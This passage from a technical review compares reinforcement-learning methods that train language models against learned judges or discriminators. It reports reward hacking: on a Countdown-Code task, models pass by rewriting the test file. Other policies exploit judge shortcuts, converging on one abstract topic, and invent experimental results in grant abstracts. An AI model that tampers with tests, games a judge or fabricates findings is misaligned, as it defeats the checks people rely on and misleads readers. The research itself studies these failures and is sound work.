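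On a set of buggy Python programs, VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept its edits about as small as those of human programmers. Training with the verifier alone reached similar accuracy, but the model rewrote whole functions despite an instruction not to.

For stories, the "verifier" was another language model that chose between the generated story and a human one. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, as measured by a different judge model. Training with the verifier alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but over half of the stories it produced had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of the human stories.

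The third task had a flawed verifier. In Countdown-Code, the model writes its expression in one file and receives the test in another, so it can pass by changing the test. About 10% of the demonstrations also did this. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, and the model cheated in 1% of answers. With supervised training followed by verifier training, the model cheated in more than 96% of answers, however strong the KL penalty for moving away from the supervised model. A cheating answer can share most of its tokens with an honest one, so the penalty hardly discourages cheating.

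VARL's training code probably contributed to this result by leaving out a step in standard GRPO, which divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the model cheats on one answer in a group of eight and gets a reward of 0.02 for it, while the other answers fail and get 0. With the division, the cheating answer would have an advantage of 2.65, the same as if its reward had been 1. Without it, the advantage is only 0.0175. Restoring the division would undo much of the discriminator's penalty.

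The low cheating rate might not last either. An ideal discriminator would reward cheating until the policy cheated about 10% of the time, the rate in the demonstrations. Training lasted only one pass through the data, and nobody tested whether cheating returns later. Removing the demonstrations that contain cheating before training would avoid the problem.

In the story experiments, the discriminator also learned a shortcut when it read full stories. It relied heavily on their length, and the length of the model's stories varied widely during training. Training became steadier and the verifier's reward rose when the discriminator instead received short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone, written by another language model. This resembles keeping images out of a robot's discriminator and has the same drawback, since the policy gets no credit for anything the description leaves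 out.

With the discriminator as the only reward, the policy made small edits on the bug-fixing task and rarely cheated on Countdown-Code, but its accuracy did not meaningfully improve on either task.

### The judge's probability as the only reward

Three months later, *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) reported a much better result without a verifier. In its method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), the judge is a separate language model that can be much larger than the policy. Each step works as follows.

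1. The policy writes several answers to each question, with a reasoning trace for each.
2. The judge receives the question and one final answer, without the trace. It outputs a single letter, A for a reference or B for a generated answer, and its probability of A is D.
3. GRPO updates the policy with D as the reward. Badly formatted answers earn 0.
4. The judge trains on the new answers and the references, unless its recent accuracy exceeds a threshold, usually 75%. A limit on consecutive skips ensures that it still updates periodically.

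Bou and colleagues tested RAL on three tasks: multiplying four-digit numbers, a version of Countdown-Code, and working out a molecule's formula from SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures. A program can grade all three tasks, but they used it only for evaluation.

| Task | Policy size | Verifier | Supervised | RAL, judge of the policy's size | RAL, larger judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
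| Multiplication | 0.6 billion | 0.938 | 0.005 | 0.861 | 0.949 (4 billion) |
| Countdown-Code | 1.7 billion | 0.858 | 0.449 | 0.718 | 0.878 (32 billion) |
| Molecular formula | 8 billion | 0.679 | 0.945 | 0.773 | 0.816 (32 billion) |

On the first two tasks, RAL with a larger judge scored slightly higher than verifier training, but the difference is within the margin of error. Bou and colleagues also trained longer with RAL than with the verifier and reported each run's best score on the evaluation problems, which favours longer runs. Even so, a policy that never received a correctness label got about 95% of its multiplications right.

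The suggested reason RAL did better on the chemistry task is that a judge can rank wrong answers. If the policy is right 5% of the time, about 66% of groups of eight answers contain no correct one, and a verifier gives such groups no training signal. A judge can still score a near miss above other wrong answers. An ideal judge would score all wrong answers 0, so this benefit comes from the judge's imperfection, much as a smooth discriminator helps when training a robot.

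Another baseline casts doubt on this explanation. It multiplied the judge's score by the verifier's result, as VARL does, and reached 0.776. That product is 0 for every wrong answer, so it can't rank near misses. If all correct formulas in a group are written the same way, the product should give the same GRPO advantages as the verifier alone. The 10-point difference must then have another cause, possibly chance variation between runs, and the same cause could account for much of RAL's lead.

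Supervised training still performed best on this task by a wide margin. The supervised models answered without a reasoning trace, which failed for multiplication but worked well for molecular formulas. Supervised training takes much less compute than RAL, so it makes sense to try it first.

The size of the judge is the main practical limit. On Countdown-Code, smaller judges stopped helping or made the policy worse. Only the judges with 14 and 32 billion parameters came close to or surpassed training with a verifier, and the largest was 19 times the size of the policy. Larger judges' scores also tracked the true error more closely. Developers can discard the judge after training, but anyone who can run such a large model could instead train the policy on the larger model's reasoning traces. Bou and colleagues did not compare the two approaches.

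The judges also got hints from their prompts. The multiplication prompt described the references as exact products, and the Countdown-Code prompt stated the rules and whether the answer had changed the test file. RARO's critic was instructed to decide which mathematical answer was correct. These prompts direct a pretrained model to use knowledge it already has, so the judges did not learn correctness from the references alone. Neither paper measured how much the hints contributed, but there is little reason to leave them out in practice.

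### Writing that no program can grade

Bou and colleagues also trained models to write scientific abstracts. In one experiment, all the references were biomedical, but the policy's prompt did not mention a field. With a frozen Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the reward kept rising while 125 of the last 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. With a judge that kept training, almost all abstracts became biomedical and their topics stayed varied. The two judges were different models with different reward formats, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of further training. Still, the result agrees with Chi and colleagues' finding that a student model exploits a frozen discriminator.

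In the hardest experiment, the policy wrote the abstract of a grant proposal to the US National Institutes of Health from its title. The policy had 32 billion parameters and the judge had 235 billion. This was the only RAL run with a replay buffer and a slow-moving copy of the judge for computing rewards. Evaluators then tried to pick the generated abstract from a pair. People with or working towards a biomedical PhD were wrong 55% of the time, compared with 44% before training and 21% to 37% for abstracts by three frontier models. A panel of five language models was wrong about 35% of the time, compared with at most 4% for the other methods.

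Training fluctuated despite these safeguards. The share of abstracts that evaluators mistook for real ones repeatedly fell and recovered. The judge's accuracy on new abstracts moved in similar cycles, while its accuracy on replayed ones stayed high. The buffer therefore seems to have kept the judge from forgetting earlier abstracts without stopping the cycles in which the policy and the judge adapted to each other.

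These abstracts also show that training against a learned judge can teach a policy to invent results. Real proposals often report preliminary results, so the policy learned to report them too. One abstract claimed that a new drug had outperformed an existing one in mice. The policy had only a title to work from, so it must have invented the experiment. The judge could not check this claim and could only reward its plausibility. Bou and colleagues propose giving real results to both the policy and the judge.

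### Where the findings conflict

The four methods need different kinds of supervision.

| Method | What it needs | What the discriminator receives | Accuracy compared with verifier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RARO | Reference answers | Two answers to one question | 3 to 10 points lower |
| R-AIRL | Expert reasoning traces with final answers that a program can match | The whole trace | 1 to 5 points lower |
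| VARL | Reference answers and a verifier | The final answer or a description of it | About the same |
| RAL | Reference answers and usually a larger judge | One final answer | About the same or higher |

The results conflict most sharply on whether a discriminator alone can improve accuracy. On Countdown-Code, using only a discriminator failed in VARL's ablation but succeeded in RAL, even with a judge no larger than the policy. A likely reason is training time, since VARL's single pass through 15,000 examples is about 117 steps, while RAL's best judge needed about 4,000 to overtake the verifier. RAL also used references that a program had checked, whereas a tenth of VARL's demonstrations showed cheating. Running VARL's ablation for longer on clean demonstrations would test both explanations.

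R-AIRL did badly when the labels recorded only the source of each trace, yet RAL and RARO use exactly such labels. The results probably differ because the discriminators receive different inputs. A bare number or formula has almost no style, so the discriminator has little to judge besides correctness. A full trace or story has many features that are easier to detect than correctness. Removing everything but the final answer is therefore an easy first defence against shortcuts.

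In RARO's ablations, the critic needed to reason and compare pairs, but RAL's judge does neither. RARO trains its critic by reinforcement learning on sampled verdicts, which gives a noisy signal and encourages a weak critic to always declare a tie. RAL avoids both problems by training its judge with cross-entropy and using a continuous probability as the reward. RARO's ablation results may therefore be due more to how it trains its critic than to a general property of judges.

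The evidence on judge size is also mixed. In Chi and colleagues' distillation experiments, using a judge larger than the student lowered the student's scores, while RAL improved with every increase in judge size in the table. A larger judge is better at checking a product or a formula, but it also notices more harmless differences between two chat responses, so size should help most when the answer leaves little room for such differences.
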